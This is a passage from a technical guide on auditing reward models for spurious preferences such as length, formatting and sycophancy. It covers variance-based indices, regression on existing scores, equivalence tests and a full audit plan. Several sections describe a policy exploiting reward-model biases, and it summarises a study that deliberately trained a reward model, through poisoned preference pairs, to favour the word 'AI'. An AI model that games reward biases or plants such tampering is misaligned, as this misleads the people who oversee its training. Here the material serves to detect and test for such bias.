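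Proportional marginal effects are also sensitive to sampling error when features are strongly correlated, because they divide by very small numbers. At a correlation of 0.95, the total index of the used feature is 0.0975. If sampling error raises the estimate for the ignored feature from 0 to 0.01, its share becomes 9%. At a correlation of 0.99, the same error raises its share to 33%. The guarantee that an ignored feature gets a share of zero therefore holds for the exact values but is unreliable in an audit with a few hundred prompts. Herin and colleagues describe the testing of their method as limited.

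### Observing a feature and setting it

The indices so far in this section describe how the reward varies among existing answers. An auditor who edits texts wants to know how the reward changes when one feature is changed and everything else stays the same. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, the indices concern E[R | L = l], the average reward of answers that have length l, while the edits concern E[R | do(L = l)], the average reward after giving every answer that length. For R = q + 0.5L with a correlation of 0.6 between q and L, the first rises by 1.1 per unit of length and the second by 0.5.

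Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Shapley values meant to explain a model's output should be based on setting the inputs rather than on observed data. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values based on observed data assign half of this difference to the ignored input, while those based on setting the inputs assign it nothing. How the features came to be correlated doesn't matter, because the question is only how the model responds to its inputs.

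This argument applies less directly to reward models because their input is text rather than a list of features. The result of setting a feature therefore also depends on the editing method and what else it changes in the text. The argument still justifies editing as the way to find out what a reward model responds to.

The correlation between a feature and quality in unedited answers still matters, because it affects which answers selection returns. Suppose the reward exactly equals quality, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. Best-of-16 selection then returns answers that are on average 1.06 standard deviations longer than the policy's usual ones, even though the reward model ignores length. If the reward is q + 0.5L, they are 1.43 standard deviations longer. Reinforcement learning can increase length further, because the policy can learn to write longer answers without making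 them better. Under the second reward, each unit of length added this way raises the reward by 0.5, which is the effect of setting length directly.

The total index also has a restricted and a free version. The Jansen formula calculates the index from the change in reward when one feature takes a new value, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of drawing that value. In the restricted version, the value comes from the feature's distribution among cases with the same values of the other features, while in the free version it comes from the feature's overall distribution. In Iooss and Prieur's example at a correlation of 0.95, the used feature has a total index of 0.0975 in the restricted version, as before, and 1 in the free version. The ignored feature has a total index of 0 in both.

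### Texts far from the training data

The free version gives the right answer here, but Borgonovo and colleagues advise against it because it creates unrealistic cases. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical gap between X₁ and X₂ is about 0.3 standard deviations in the original data and 1.4 after a free replacement. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, and the model's predictions for the pregnant men are mostly guesswork.

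They demonstrated the consequences in a simulation with ten features whose true weights they knew. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the same weight as three others. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases and measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values. For both kinds of model, this measure ranked the two correlated features above the three with equal weight, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The ranking was correct for linear regression, which extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

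A smaller simulation shows why. The true output depended only on the first of two strongly correlated features. A random forest mostly learned this within the range of the training data, but its predictions outside that range depended on both features.

This extra dependence is an error for researchers who want to learn about the world from a model, but in an audit it is a real property of the reward model, and a policy may learn to exploit it. How likely this is depends on how improbable the texts are. Under the formula for the best policy given earlier, a text that is a million times less probable than an ordinary answer under the starting model needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become equally likely, which is only 1.4 points when β = 0.1. The auditor can therefore calculate each edited text's probability under the starting model and report separately the effects that appear only in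 texts too improbable for their reward to matter.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose several ways to avoid unrealistic cases. In one, they first convert every feature to a normal distribution, so that the new values stay within the observed range. They then predict a feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among cases, and add them back to the predictions. But this method estimates the restricted total index, so a feature that the model uses will again appear unimportant if it has a near-duplicate.

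Another of their methods moves a feature only a short distance from its original value and divides the change in output by the size of the step. It then squares and averages these ratios and rescales the average by the variances of the feature and the output. In Iooss and Prieur's example, the result is 1 for the used feature and 0 for the ignored one, whatever the correlation between them. An audit of length would start from real answers and change an 80-word answer to 100 words instead of 400. Small steps do not work for features that are either present or absent, and they can miss a bonus that starts only at a much greater length.

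### Which measure answers which question

Editing a feature tests whether the reward model depends on it, while sampled answers show whether the reward rises with it in practice, and the two results can differ. If editing an answer's length doesn't change its reward, but longer sampled answers receive higher rewards, the reward model is responding to something correlated with length, which may be quality or another spurious feature. If editing the length changes the reward, but length and reward are unrelated across sampled answers, opposing effects are cancelling, and a policy could still increase its reward by changing the length of its answers.

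The last column of the table gives the variance-based result for Iooss and Prieur's example at a correlation of 0.95. In the third row, the other feature is true quality.

| Audit question | Measure | Texts | Used feature / ignored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model read this feature? | Effect in points and free total index | Edited | 1 / 0 |
| Does the reward rise with it in practice? | Change in average reward per unit and first-order index | Unedited | 1 / 0.90 |
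| Does it matter among equally good answers? | Index of the feature given quality | Unedited, with quality ratings | 0.10 / 0 |
| Does it explain variance that no other listed feature can? | Independent total index | Unedited | 0.10 / 0 |
| What is its share if correlated features split their overlap equally? | Shapley effect | Unedited | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| What is its share if an ignored feature must get nothing? | Proportional marginal effect | Unedited | 1 / 0 |

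## Auditing from existing scores when texts cannot be edited

Sometimes an auditor has only a file of answers with their rewards and some measured features, such as length, number of list items and perhaps a quality rating. Another company may own the reward model, or its developer may have retired it. The auditor then cannot score edited texts and has to rely on existing differences between answers. These can show that the reward rises with a feature, but not whether the reward model responds to that feature or to something correlated with it.

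### Regressing the reward on the features

The usual tool is linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the reward from the features:

R = α(prompt) + β₁X₁ + … + β_dX_d + error

Giving each prompt its own constant α(prompt) has the same effect as centring the rewards and features within each prompt. With two answers per prompt, this is equivalent to regressing the reward margin on the differences in features, so a pair in which both answers use lists provides no information about the effect of lists.

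The coefficient βᵢ is the average difference in reward between answers that differ by one unit in feature i and match on every other listed feature. It equals the effect of editing the feature only if the features' effects are additive and no unlisted feature both affects the reward and varies with feature i. Quality is the most likely omission. The table shows regression estimates for R = q + 0.5L, where quality q and length L have a correlation of 0.6. Half of the variance in the noisy rating is error.

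| Features in the regression | Coefficient of length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.10 | 65% |
| Length and a noisy rating of quality | 0.87 | 79% |
| Length and true quality | 0.50 | 100% |

Adding the noisy rating removes less than half of the error in the length coefficient. An auditor who reports "controlling for quality" may therefore have controlled for only part of it.

Because the relationship here is linear, the explained variance (R²) of a regression on length alone equals the first-order Sobol' index of length, and adding length to a regression on quality raises R² by the total index of length. These equalities fail when effects are curved or features interact. For example, with the reward 0.5fs, a regression on formatting and tone detects no effect unless the auditor adds their product as a column.

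### SEAL: a regression audit of two reward models

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) ran a regression of this kind on hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations. People had marked the more helpful or harmless conversation in each pair. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, which the data were meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. Their paper, *SEAL*, calls each coefficient a feature imprint.

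The team compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on the same three plus hh-rlhf.

| Feature of the last answer | Imprint without hh-rlhf | Imprint with hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive sentiment (per step) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
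| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Harmlessness went from a penalty to the largest bonus, which is good evidence that the second model learned what it was meant to learn from the data. Eloquence is harder to interpret. Its imprint of 0.81 could be a spurious bonus, but eloquent answers may also be better in ways that a yes-or-no label for helpfulness misses. The imprint of −0.38 for coherence shows that a single coefficient can be misleading, since the reward model probably doesn't penalize coherence itself. The coefficient compares coherent and incoherent answers that GPT-4 Turbo considered equally helpful, honest and eloquent, and incoherent answers that still earn all those labels are unusual.

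The labels are another weakness. One feature, the quality of the user's vocabulary, is the same for both answers in a pair, so with a constant for each prompt it should explain nothing. Its imprint was nevertheless 0.21, about nine standard errors from zero, probably because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes judged the same user's words differently depending on the answer that followed. If labelling alone can produce an imprint of 0.21, those of honesty (−0.17) and manipulation (−0.18) mean little. Revel and colleagues also had two smaller language models relabel 1% of the data. Their labels agreed well with GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but were in some cases uncorrelated with them for eloquence and sentiment.

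The paper's best-known figure, 26%, is defined in the body as the share of all pairs in which the second reward model scored the rejected answer higher. The abstract instead links it to the parts of the dataset where language models disagreed with the human labels. The figure is an ordinary error rate, down from 43% for the first model, and doesn't measure the effect of spoiler features. Some of these errors may come from the human labels rather than the reward model. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly.

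The study first appeared in August 2024. Its reward models have 435 million parameters and are built on DeBERTa, like the weakest of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. The imprints are therefore little evidence about current reward models, but an auditor can run the same regression on any file of scores.

### First-order indices from a single sample

Regression can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. Here are eight answers, sorted by length:

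| Words | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred reward | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The reward peaks at medium length, so the best-fitting straight line is flat and explains none of the variance. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that can detect this pattern. The auditor sorts the answers by one feature, multiplies each reward by the next one (and the last by the first), and averages the products. Subtracting the squared mean reward from this average and dividing by the variance of the rewards gives an estimate of the first-order index. In this example, the products average 1.75, the mean is zero and the variance is 2.5, so the estimate is 0.70.

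The method works for the same reason as the swapped columns of the Saltelli formula, because neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same length but are otherwise unrelated. The auditor finds matching pairs in the file instead of writing them. Re-sorting the file by another feature gives that feature's index, so one sample is enough for all first-order indices.

Gamboa and colleagues compared this sorting estimator with a swapped-column design on a standard test function with six smooth, independent inputs, giving each method 700 evaluations. The sorting estimator's average squared error was about six to nine times smaller. When features are correlated, it still estimates the first-order index, but that index can be large for a feature that the reward model ignores.

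Sorting is unnecessary for a feature that is either present or absent. If it occurs in a fraction p of answers, its index is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the average scores with and without it, divided by the variance of all the scores. For counts with many ties, the auditor can divide the answers into groups and measure how much the groups' average scores vary. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) generalizes this to any way of dividing the sample. Using too many groups inflates the index, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. With 500 answers in 50 groups, a feature with no effect gets an index of about 10%.

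The usual bootstrap for confidence intervals redraws answers with replacement, so some appear more than once. The sorting method then places copies of the same answer next to each other, which inflates the index. Drawing smaller samples of prompts without replacement avoids this.

### Why total indices are harder

Calculating a feature's total index requires the share of variance that all the other features explain together. An auditor can't sort answers by nine features at once, but can look for answers that are similar in all nine. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) use this approach in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, multiplying each output by those of its nearest neighbours.

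Near neighbours become rare as d, the number of features to match, grows. With one or two features, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. With three or more, the error is only guaranteed to shrink at a rate of about 1/n^(1/d). With nine features, halving the error could take 2⁹ = 512 times as many answers.

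The error also inflates the tenth feature's total index. Poorly matched neighbours have less similar rewards, so the other nine features seem to explain less of the variance than they do, and the leftover variance is attributed to the tenth. If the nine really explain 95% of the variance but the estimate is 70%, the tenth gets a total index of 30% even if the reward model ignores it.

da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023), in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*, prove that a different estimator can reach the 1/√n rate for any number of features. It weights pairs of observations by their distance, with some weights negative so that the errors from imperfect matches cancel. But it assumes a smooth relationship, and the required smoothness rises with the number of features. With nine, the average output must have at least four derivatives, the fourth of which is itself fairly smooth.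 This makes no sense for features such as the presence of a list.

Unlike in a designed experiment, the listed features never account for nearly all of the variation in a file of real answers. Even with a perfect estimator, the usual formula for a feature's total index therefore includes variation from things that aren't on the list. If ten features together explain 60% of the variance and nine of them explain 58%, the formula gives the tenth a total index of 42%, of which 40 points come from unlisted things. The auditor should instead report the difference between the two explained shares, which is 2 points.

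Chatterjee and colleagues use nearest neighbours for an easier task, testing whether a group of features predicts the output at all. If the group doesn't predict the output, their estimate is unbiased, however many features the group contains. An auditor could test all formatting features together this way before trying to separate their effects.

### What happens when a correlated feature is added

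*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows how much a coefficient can depend on the other features in the list. The study analysed about 137,000 human votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. It used a Bradley–Terry model that included which language model wrote each answer. The study did not involve a reward model, but reward models learn from comparisons like these and could inherit their patterns.

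The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature raised an answer's odds of winning.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

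The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete language measurements. On those same votes, the figure for bold text fell from 20.4% with formatting features alone to 11.0% after adding length and language features such as readability and variety of vocabulary. Lists lost nearly all their apparent effect, and what remained was not statistically significant. An auditor who tested only lists would have reported a clear preference for them.

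None of these columns gives the true effect of formatting. If people vote for longer answers because they are more complete, controlling for length removes some of the confusion between formatting and completeness. But bold text might also help readers in a way that correlates with completeness, in which case the control removes part of a real effect. The effects are modest in any case. An 11% increase in the odds of winning raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%.

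Leaving out the identity of the language model changed the result even more. The full regression then gave 29.1% for bold text instead of 11.0%, because the models that users preferred also tended to use more bold text. An auditor whose file contains answers from several language models should therefore include a separate constant for each model.

The effects again differed between contexts in ways the averages did not show. Code blocks had almost no effect in the formatting-only regression, but were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. In the full regression, the figure for bold text was 15.8% when users voted after one turn and 3.1% when they voted after several. Users chose how long to continue, so the conversations may have differed in other ways.

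Zilinskas and colleagues then tested whether removing these associations gives a better ranking of language models. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. They compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. Controlling for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Controlling for all three lowered the correlation with six. The adjustment changed what the ranking measured, but these comparisons give no evidence that it made the ranking a better measure of ability.

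### Subtracting the surface features

An auditor may be tempted to fix the scores in the file by residualisation, which subtracts the part of the reward that surface features predict. The toy reward shows why this is risky. Let quality and length again have a correlation of 0.6, and compare a perfect reward model, R = q, with a biased one, R = q + 0.5L. Regression on length gives slopes of 0.6 and 1.1, so the adjusted scores are

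q − 0.6L and (q + 0.5L) − 1.1L = q − 0.6L

The two adjusted scores are identical, so the adjustment removes the difference the auditor was looking for. The adjusted score has no correlation with length, but it deducts 0.6 points for each extra unit of length. Its correlation with quality is 0.80, compared with 1 for the perfect model's original score and 0.96 for the biased model's. In this example, residualisation raises the score's correlation with quality only if length has more than about 2.1 times the weight of quality in the original reward.

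Weon and Kang, whose code audit used edited solutions, also tested residualisation on unedited data. Their main test used SQuAD, a collection of questions with passages that contain the answers. They scored 8,000 sentences with a model that rates how relevant a sentence is to a question. This is not a reward model, but the statistical problem is the same. Surface features, mainly word overlap with the question and sentence length, explained 49% of the variance in the model's scores. In the code audit, surface features explained 28% of the variance in the small reward model's scores.

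They fixed their procedure before scoring anything:

1. Predict from surface features alone which sentences contain the answer.
2. Set aside the sentences that this prediction gets wrong. These form the "slice".
3. Predict the relevance score from the surface features and subtract the prediction.
4. Compare how well the score separates right from wrong sentences before and after the subtraction.

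The measure in the last step is the probability that a randomly chosen right sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.706 to 0.882 on the slice but fell from 0.932 to 0.836 over all sentences.

The gain on the slice is real, and most of it remained when different annotators supplied the labels for the final comparison. But the slice consists of cases where the surface features are misleading, so subtracting their contribution tends to help there whether or not the scorer was biased. In a simulation by Weon and Kang where the score did not depend on the surface feature, residualisation still raised performance on the slice from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall performance fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

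The correction also can't be applied only where it helps, because finding that slice requires the right answers. Selecting the sentences that the surface features marked as likely answers needs no labels, but performance fell from 0.912 to 0.812 with this selection.

On WikiQA, another set of questions and candidate sentences, surface features explained 31% and 36% of the variance in scores from two older scorers, but only 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 prompted as a judge. The judge was also more accurate, at 0.925 overall compared with 0.864 for one of the older scorers. However, a poor scorer can also have a low share, as a third and much weaker older scorer did at under 2%. These shares include only linear relationships between the features and the scores.

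The surface share depends on the texts as well as on the scorer. Weon and Kang showed this by changing which solutions from their code audit were in the sample, while keeping the scores already assigned. When comments were equally common in correct and buggy code, formatting explained none of the variance in Claude Opus 5's scores. When the correct solutions had comments and the buggy ones did not, the share rose to 71%. The judge was still recognising correct code, but because that code had comments in this sample, residualisation removed much of what the judge had got right.

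### What the file can support

An audit of existing scores can identify features that the reward model may depend on and describe an association in one dataset. For example, an auditor might defensibly report that, among answers to the same prompt in the dataset, those with a list scored 0.3 points higher on average than those without, given equal word count and equal human ratings. This result would not establish that the reward model favours lists. Finding no association would not establish that the model ignores them either, because opposing effects can cancel.

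The auditor can still show how fragile a finding is. Assuming the effects are additive, the 0.3-point association would disappear if answers with lists were better in some unrecorded way worth 0.3 points. Where good answers outscore bad ones by 3 points on average, that is only a tenth of the gap, so the finding is weak. An association of 2 points would be much harder to explain by unrecorded differences in quality. The auditor should also report each coefficient with the feature alone, with related features added, and with the full list of features, as in the French study. A coefficient that hardly changes is a better reason to suspect that the reward model depends on the feature than one that falls by nine-tenths.

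Some files happen to contain pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. The same answer may appear with and without Markdown, or a policy may have produced two answers to a prompt that are identical except for an opening compliment. A few dozen such pairs can reveal more about the reward model than thousands of unrelated answers, provided that the auditor searches for them by comparing texts, without looking at the rewards. If the file has no such pairs and the auditor later gains access to the reward model, the suspected features at the top of the list are the first to test by editing.

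## Testing the audit and reaching a verdict

To conclude that a reward model ignores a feature, an auditor has to show that any effect of the feature is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, called the equivalence margin, and that the audit would have detected a larger effect. An estimate close to zero is not enough, because a small or noisy audit can miss a real dependence.

### Why a non-significant effect proves little

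After Weon and Kang corrected the small reward model's scores for nine formatting features, adding comments to correct code changed the score by −0.041 points. The 95% interval, from 353 problems, ran from −0.110 to 0.031. It includes zero, but also a penalty of 0.11 points, larger than the original bonus of 0.083. Weon and Kang therefore claim only that the correction weakened the effect. They have good evidence for that, because the interval for the change in the effect is much narrower, from −0.142 to −0.104.

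An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The auditor starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin ε, in one direction or the other, and has to reject both possibilities. With an estimated effect D and standard error SE, this means passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

(D − ε)/SE < −1.645 and (D + ε)/SE > 1.645

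Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the effect lies between −ε and ε. Running two tests does not require a stricter threshold. If the true effect is at or above ε, a false pass requires the first test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the second test to reject as well cannot make a false pass more likely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general form of this argument.

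Suppose the auditor of the corrected code reward allows comments to be worth at most half as much as correctness. Correct code scored 0.158 points above buggy code when neither had comments, so the margin is 0.079. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.036. The first test's statistic is −3.3, which rules out a bonus of 0.079 or more. The second test's statistic is 1.06, which is too small to rule out a penalty of that size. The 90% interval runs from about −0.100 to 0.018, which extends past −0.079, so the reward fails the audit.

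If the estimate stayed at −0.041, about 860 problems would narrow the interval enough to pass. But if −0.041 is the true effect, an audit of that size would have only a 50% chance of passing, and raising that to 80% would take nearly 2,000 problems. The set that Weon and Kang drew on has 500. With 353 problems, even a reward unaffected by comments would have passed only 42% of the time, so the failure reflects the size of the audit as much as the reward model.

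An auditor can also report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in studying what language models can report about their own computation. For the corrected code reward, this margin is 0.100 points, or 63% of the effect of correctness. Readers can compare it with the margin they consider acceptable.

An effect can also be statistically significant and still pass. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 language models solved English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Four models showed a significant difference, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, and all 12 passed with a margin of 10 points. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90% interval for a difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, which excludes zero but fits narrowly within the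 margin of 0.25.

Passing the test does not rule out effects that cancel in the average. In the corrected code reward, the effect of comments still had a standard deviation of about 0.68 points across problems, more than eight times the margin. The auditor should therefore also set a limit on the average squared effect.

### How large may the effect be?

The usual approach is to compare the feature's effect with a difference that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models is 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. For a reward model, the difference that matters might be the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers. Half of that gap, the margin in the code example, is lenient because two such features together could outweigh correctness.

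This method is impractical when the reward model barely responds to quality. On HumanEval, the same model scored correct code only 0.039 points above buggy code, so the largest format effect the test could allow, half that gap, is about 0.02. Even with no format effect remaining, a corrected reward would need roughly 8,500 problems for an 80% chance of passing, and Weon and Kang had 146. A model with so small a gap is already unfit to judge code, however it responds to comments.

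The auditor can instead decide how many preferences the feature may overturn. Suppose better answers outscore worse ones by 3 points on average, and the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model then ranks 6.7% of pairs wrongly. If every worse answer received a bonus of 0.28 points, the error rate would rise to 8.7%. An auditor who accepts an increase of two percentage points would set the margin at 0.28. The gaps should be measured on the answers that the reward model will compare in use, because a policy's answers to one prompt may be much closer in quality than the pairs in a benchmark.

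A margin chosen this way may still be too wide for reinforcement learning. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, a constant bonus of b points multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(b/β). A bonus of 0.28 with β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with the feature from 10% to 65%, and a bonus of 0.05 with β = 0.01 would raise it from 10% to 94%. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is this weak, no practical margin can guarantee that the policy won't adopt the feature. The margin only limits how much quality the policy would give up by adopting it.

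Small effects also add up. If 12 features each have an effect of 0.28, a policy could gain 3.4 points by using them all, which is more than the average gap between good and bad answers. Dividing the margin by 12 would prevent this but require 144 times as many prompts.

Some studies derive the margin from the data, which is riskier. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases it on how much a group of baseline language models differ from one another. With reward models, this method could miss a bias that most of them share. Zang and colleagues let the user choose the margin, but in their training experiment they set it to the largest statistically non-significant effect among the ten reward models. A smaller audit leaves larger effects non-significant, so it would produce a larger margin. Their procedure flags a reward model only if its effect is both significant and above the margin, so a very small audit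 would flag almost nothing.

A known difference can show that a margin is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested whether several language model designs perform equally well, using margins of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 on the training loss. As a control, it included a design known to differ, and the 90% interval for the difference in loss ran from −0.041 to −0.025. The control fails the equivalence test with a margin of 0.03, as it should, but would pass with 0.05.

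### Many features and many groups

Testing 12 features produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does. Holm's method limits the risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This suits a final verdict, where even one false alarm matters.

A first screening can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. With L features, it finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no greater than 0.05k/L, and flags the features with those p-values. Zang and colleagues use a version that divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the feature has no effect, so a kind of change that often matters gets a higher threshold.

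With equivalence tests, by contrast, an auditor who wants to state that the reward model ignores all 12 features needs every one to pass, and can test each at the 5% level without correction. But if each harmless feature has an 80% chance of passing, all 12 pass only about 7% of the time. For the whole set to have an 80% chance, each feature needs about a 98% chance. The auditor needs Holm's method only for claims about whichever individual features happened to pass.

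The auditor also needs to cluster the intervals by prompt, as in the paired test, or the equivalence test becomes too easy to pass. Suppose the 800 differences in the earlier clustering example averaged 0.02 points instead of 0.30. Without clustering, the 90% interval would end at 0.078, inside a margin of 0.10, and pass. With clustering, it would end at 0.112 and fail.

### Large effects from two or three pairs

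*reward-lens* includes a quick test for five biases. It scores pairs of answers and reports the effect size as Cohen's d. A positive value means that the reward model gives higher scores, on average, to the versions with the suspected bias.

| Feature | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
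| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

With two pairs, d has to exceed about 9 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The two reward models' apparently opposite responses to confidence and formatting are not significant, although they count as large by the usual convention of 0.8. If confidence had no effect and the differences were normally distributed, a value as extreme as Skywork's −2.08 would occur about one time in five. Only ArmoRM's penalty for sycophancy is significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for testing several features. The infinite values for repetition come from dividing by a standard deviation of zero, because a single pair has no spread.

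The paper calls these effects directional only and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature, with intervals. Thirty pairs give a standard error of roughly 0.18 for a small d, so they are enough to detect a large effect but far too few to rule out a small one. In the corrected code reward, the margin of 0.079 points corresponds to a d of only about 0.12.

### Checks on the audit itself

An auditor can test the procedure by planting a dependence of known size. The simplest way is to add a bonus to the saved scores, for example 0.28 points for every text that contains a list. A program should check each finished text for a list, because the rewriter may not have followed its instruction. If one text in ten has the wrong format, the audit will recover only about 0.22 points, which reveals the failed edits. The auditor can also add a bonus that applies only to German answers, to see whether the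 audit finds interactions. Neither test needs new texts or scores.

A more realistic check uses a reward model that acquired a bias in training. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, produced one that favours the word "AI". They first trained a language model so that, for prompts containing "can you", it gave either good answers that mentioned AI often or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Nothing in the labels used to train the reward model indicated whether quality or the word had decided the ranking.

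To measure the bias, Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write two answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. The answers in each pair were meant to match in helpfulness, safety and length, but one used the word "AI" frequently. They also scored the pairs with four independent reward models.

| Reward model | Average with "AI" | Average without | Version with "AI" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased pairs | 5.84 | 5.23 | 76.9% |
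| Skywork | 3.18 | 7.70 | 24.2% |
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | 13.8% |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 12.9% |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 30.3% |

A working audit method should find the 0.61-point bonus in the first model. The results from the other four models show that zero is the wrong baseline here, because forcing "AI" into an answer tends to make it worse. GPT-4.1 chose the version without "AI" in 79.4% of pairs in a similar set. The biased model therefore departs from good judgement by more than 0.61 points, so an auditor should run known-good reward models alongside the known-bad one.

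The same data can test an audit that uses existing scores. Skywork gave answers sampled from the tampered language model an average score of −6.34 if they contained "AI" and −37.4 if they didn't, because the answers with "AI" were much better. An auditor who compared these averages would report that the word adds 31 points, although the edited pairs show that Skywork penalises it.

This is an easy test, because the word "AI" appears so often. Hahm and colleagues also built training sets in which only 0%, 3% or 5% of the pairs linked the word to quality. At 5%, best-of-n selection increased the use of "AI" about as much as it did with the original biased set. Running the audit on reward models trained on sets like these would show how weak a bias it can detect.

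The opposite check uses a control feature that should have no effect. The auditor can take two control edits of each answer, label one "treated" at random, and run the full analysis. If the 90% interval does not fit inside the margin, the audit is too noisy to support an equivalence claim. If repeated runs give significant effects much more than 5% of the time, the analysis has an error, such as ignoring clustering by prompt.

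The auditor should also check whether unintended differences reveal which version is which. In Weon and Kang's first set, a classifier that saw only formatting scored 0.638, where 0.5 is chance. After they gave all solutions the same layout, its score fell below chance, to 0.398, because of how they had split the data. When one version of a problem is in the training set and a near-identical version is in the test set, the classifier learns the first version's label and wrongly applies it to the second. When they kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split, the classifier scored exactly 0.500.

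Finally, the auditor should repeat the main edits with a different rewriter or template, because the two docstring templates in the code audit had effects of opposite sign. If the effects from two sets of edits differ by more than their intervals allow, the auditor should split the feature into narrower ones and test each separately.

### A complete plan and its cost

Suppose an auditor has 12 suspected features and a margin of 0.28 points. The auditor uses 500 prompts, 100 each of English conversation, German conversation, maths, code and how-to requests. For each prompt, the auditor keeps two of the policy's answers, one that human raters judged good and one they judged flawed. Grouping the answers by prompt type and quality gives ten groups of 100.

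1. Score the 1,000 original answers. The gaps between good and flawed answers determine the margin, which the auditor writes down before going further.
2. Screen the 12 features with Morris's method on 200 answers to other prompts, 20 for each group. Rewrite each answer 14 times: once to change each feature, and twice without changing any. One unchanged version is the baseline, and the other measures the noise.
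3. Decompose the variance for the features that survive, here assumed to be four. Write all 16 combinations for another 100 answers, twice over, so that noise does not inflate the squared coefficients.
4. Measure the signed effect of the four features in each of the ten groups, using the 1,000 original answers. Rewrite each answer once per feature and once unchanged. If step 3 shows that two features interact, report the effect of each separately for both values of the other.
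5. Repeat step 4 with a different rewriter on 200 of the answers.

| Stage | Starting answers | Versions of each | Rewritten texts | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the margin | 1,000 | original only | 0 | 1,000 |
| Screen 12 features | 200 | 14 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Decompose 4 features | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Signed effects by group | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Second rewriter | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
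| Total | | | 12,000 | 13,000 |

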